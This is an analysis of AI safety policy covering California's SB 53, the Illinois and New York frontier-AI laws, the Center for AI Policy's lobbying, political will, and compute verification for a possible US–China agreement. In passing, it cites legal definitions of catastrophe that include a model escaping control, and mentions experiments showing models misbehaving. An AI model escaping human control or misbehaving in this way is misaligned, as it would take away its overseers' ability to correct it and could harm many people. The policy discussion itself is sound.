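The history of SB 53 is the best evidence that proposals lacked political support rather than detail. In mid-2025 the bill still required yearly audits, starting in 2030 because, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained, the new industry of AI auditors needed a few years to grow. By September, legislators had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee said they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Several business and technology trade groups had opposed it or demanded amendments, though Anthropic supported it.

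California's legislators therefore already had wording for an audit requirement and took it out. About nine months later, Illinois passed a very similar requirement that had more powerful supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, which passed with broad bipartisan support, the Daily Herald reported. It passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

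Two states are a small sample, and other things differed too. By 2026 auditors had more experience, and large developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so an Illinois audit was less of a burden than it would have been a year earlier. Illinois legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

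New York is a more mixed case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul complained the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her complaint is consistent with missing detail being the problem, but the legislature fixed it mostly by copying California. All three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The definition covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. New York made one demand slightly stricter. A developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas in California it need only describe how it "approaches" them. The penalties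 were also cut by 90%, but that did not make the bill more specific.

By the summer of 2024, missing proposals no longer explained why audits and incident reports were not required by law, though they may explain earlier delays. Nobody had a bill like SB 1047 ready when Schumer promised legislation in June 2023. Writing one took about a year once people tried, which suggests that they could have closed the gap earlier with fairly little effort, though it seems very unlikely that a legislature would have passed such a bill in 2021.

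Parts of the later laws relied on industry practices that did not exist in 2021. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and its opening section notes that the major companies were already doing so voluntarily. They began in 2023, so anyone drafting such a bill in 2021 would have had to devise the practice themselves.

### Green-Lowe's case for advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington non-profit that openly lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. In a series of 2025 posts, he argued that the field spent far too much on research and too little on advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance employed the equivalent of about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates.

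He thought the central problem was incentives. A company that releases a model too early keeps the profits and the glory, but suffers only part of the harm if the model helps someone start an epidemic. He thought researchers already understood this well enough, and that changing it would take political effort to pass laws, not further studies.

CAIP had a complete bill, which Wasil had lacked in his 2023 meetings. It published the Responsible AI Act in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal to Republicans. The revised version relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The bill would have required audits of frontier models and let a small government office block a model if the office found its audit unsatisfactory. Anyone selling at least 100 specialised AI chips wholesale in a quarter would have had to report the sales.

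CAIP held 406 meetings in Congress in less than two years with an average of about six staff. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe attributed this to Congress passing almost nothing on any subject.

This record supports only half of Green-Lowe's argument. A detailed bill was available and hundreds of congressional staff had a chance to ask about it, so a lack of proposals can't have been what stopped Congress. But it gives little reason to expect that more meetings would have succeeded. Six people may have been too few, as Green-Lowe believed, but Congress might also have ignored a much larger group.

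Green-Lowe's example of a policy that lacked political support is more persuasive. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act of 2024 would have spent $5 million developing rules to make laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check their buyers. The fear was that a terrorist could use AI to design a biological weapon and order the parts by post. The bill was cheap, specific and relatively uncontroversial, yet CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. Green-Lowe thought that when nobody endorses such a bill, members of Congress conclude that experts don't consider the danger important.

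A public list of endorsements leaves out private support, and other groups may have preferred to work on the 2024 bill on AI and biological risk that he ranked above this one. But endorsing a bill takes very little effort, so if a field full of people worried about engineered pandemics produced only one endorsement, it was probably not organised to support bills.

Green-Lowe also went after the uncertainty that had kept the field quiet. He thought radical doubt made sense only when a subject was very new, and that by 2025 even Muehlhauser's word "tentative" was too weak for most AI governance policies. He offered a rough calculation. A 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths, valued conservatively at $1 million each, is worth

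0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion.

He put the cost of CAIP's preferred rules at about $1 billion a year for companies and $60 million for the government.

On these figures, cost alone is a poor objection to the rules. But the calculation omits sign uncertainty, the chance that the rules would make the catastrophe more likely. If that chance were 0.05%, the benefit would halve to $500 billion, and if it were also 0.1%, the benefit would be zero.

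Green-Lowe answered several versions of this objection. For example, he did not believe regulation would drive developers overseas, because they already put up with Silicon Valley's rents and taxes and their staff would not want to move to China. If a rule did start to drive companies away, legislators could weaken it. But he lobbied Congress in the first place because it very rarely repeals its own laws, which makes this last answer less convincing. He had a partial solution in the CAIP bill, which would have set up an office to keep the technical thresholds up to date.

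He also disagreed with the case for waiting. He expected AI to change faster every year, so he thought legislators in 2028 would feel more confused than those in 2025.

CAIP did not last long enough to test the argument. When Green-Lowe began the series, CAIP had enough money left for 30 days. Donors did not cover the shortfall, and it shut down. A supporter who wrote about the closure in 2026 did not know why grantmakers had declined to fund it, and acknowledged that they may have had good reasons.

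### Political will in 2026

That supporter runs a think tank that briefs officials in Europe and at international bodies, and largely agreed with Green-Lowe. In an online post in mid-2026, the supporter argued that political will was now the main constraint on AI safety and that a lack of ideas clearly was not. The supporter admitted having a stake in the answer, since funders who agreed might give the think tank more money.

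According to the post, about 40 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, up from a handful in early 2023. Of the 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance, about 7% raised loss of control and less than 1% mentioned anything like human extinction. The writer guessed that at least a third of the policymakers at international meetings had never had a serious conversation about the subject, rather than having considered the risk and rejected it.

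DNA screening has had more time, more detail and a more powerful sponsor than most measures. Two years after the bill that only CAIP endorsed, the White House had included screening in its AI Action Plan, but the law still did not require it.

Companies had also failed to adopt known precautions. In one independent rating of their safety practices, the best company scored 35%, while a company that copied every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%. That gap supports the writer's case, because the best company could have closed it without inventing anything. The remaining 41 points support the researchers' case, because even a fully willing company could not have earned them by copying others in the industry.

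It isn't clear that money can buy political will. The writer cited a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known ways to change people's minds, moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. A half-hour with a busy minister's adviser should therefore achieve almost nothing by itself. The writer proposed that many organisations repeat the same message for years, and that funders stop treating such repetition as waste. If this is right, Wasil's 50 to 70 meetings and CAIP's 406 were far too few to show what advocacy could do.

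Advocates had also made things harder for themselves. About ten groups, most of which had signed a public call for international limits on AI, sent a joint submission to another consultation without naming any risks. They worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. As a result, the groups asked for limits without explaining what the limits were supposed to prevent.

### What still needs designing

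People who disagree with this usually have harder measures in mind than audits or incident reports. If the United States and China agreed not to train any model above a certain size, each would need to know how much computing the other was using, including in undisclosed data centres. Inspectors would have to count operations without learning commercial or military secrets. Neither government could sue the other for lying, the way Illinois can sue a company that lies about its framework.

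According to the 2026 post, existing verification methods were good enough to make a start. Others expect governments to become willing on their own once AI frightens them, and think verification will then be the obstacle to an agreement. A scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, depends on a US–China agreement by 2029. If that date is about right, engineers have roughly three years to design the inspections and need to start before politicians ask for them.

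Even the measures that have passed leave work unfinished. The Illinois General Assembly requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but somebody will have to write most of the standards for frontier model safety by 2028. If those standards are weak, an auditor could approve almost anything.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions need to change. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the loss of that power among the concessions to opponents. In this case weak support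 made the design worse, because the state must now pass a new law each time it wants to correct SB 53.

Support for the wrong rule could be worse than no support. The policy analyst Dean Ball takes the prospect of superhuman AI fairly seriously, but argues that governments in a hurry will adopt bad rules and then be stuck with them. The 2026 post attributed this disagreement mostly to different estimates of how likely a catastrophe was. Someone who puts the risk at 50% will accept a clumsy law that someone who puts it at 2% would reject. But those estimates explain only part of the disagreement, because a law that made things worse would be a bad idea at either figure.

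Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has made a different objection. He argues that when advocates raise the alarm without offering concrete proposals, people may respond by racing to build the technology themselves, as the founders of OpenAI did. On this view, a shortage of proposals does more damage as political interest grows. The writer partly agreed, but thought the danger had mostly passed because advocates now had plenty of specific requests. By the same reasoning, the danger would have been real for someone stirring up interest in 2019.

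### The funder's later account

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, published shortly before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Berger and Oehlsen described how the organization's thinking had changed. When it began work on the subject in 2015, they wrote, there "weren't many obvious interventions to make". They also quoted Muehlhauser's 2020 doubts about regulation and faster progress. Because of this uncertainty, they said, Open Philanthropy had funded academic research, new institutions and training, and had deliberately supported people who disagreed with one another.

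By 2025 they thought that governments had "many policy levers they can and should use right now". The proposals they found valuable included SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill. Green-Lowe thought little of the federal bill because it dealt only with the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and not with AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. So the two sides now disagreed about which proposals were worth having, rather than whether there was anything to propose.

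Berger and Oehlsen gave several reasons for the change. AI had advanced quickly, leading companies and scientists had publicly acknowledged the worst risks, experiments had begun to show models misbehaving, and governments had started to treat AI as a matter of national power. None of these reasons directly resolves Muehlhauser's question about whether tighter rules in the West would push development to less careful countries. They do make inaction look more dangerous, which can justify a policy even when its effects remain in doubt. Berger and Oehlsen still saw "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about what different policies would do, and were usually sceptical of regulation that did not address the most extreme risks.

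They also noticed that AI's economic importance had created a "new and well-financed opposition" to many safety efforts. Early advocates had faced less opposition because less money was at stake. A proposal that would have met mostly indifference in 2019 was likely to meet organised resistance in 2025, so the field had gained better proposals and stronger opponents at about the same time.

However, Berger and Oehlsen named a different constraint from ideas or political will. They wrote that the field had a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck", which is close to the first of the three bottlenecks Muehlhauser had listed in 2021. In 2026 their colleague Asya Bergal went further, arguing that many people about to join research organisations would do more good by founding or joining groups that recruit and train others.
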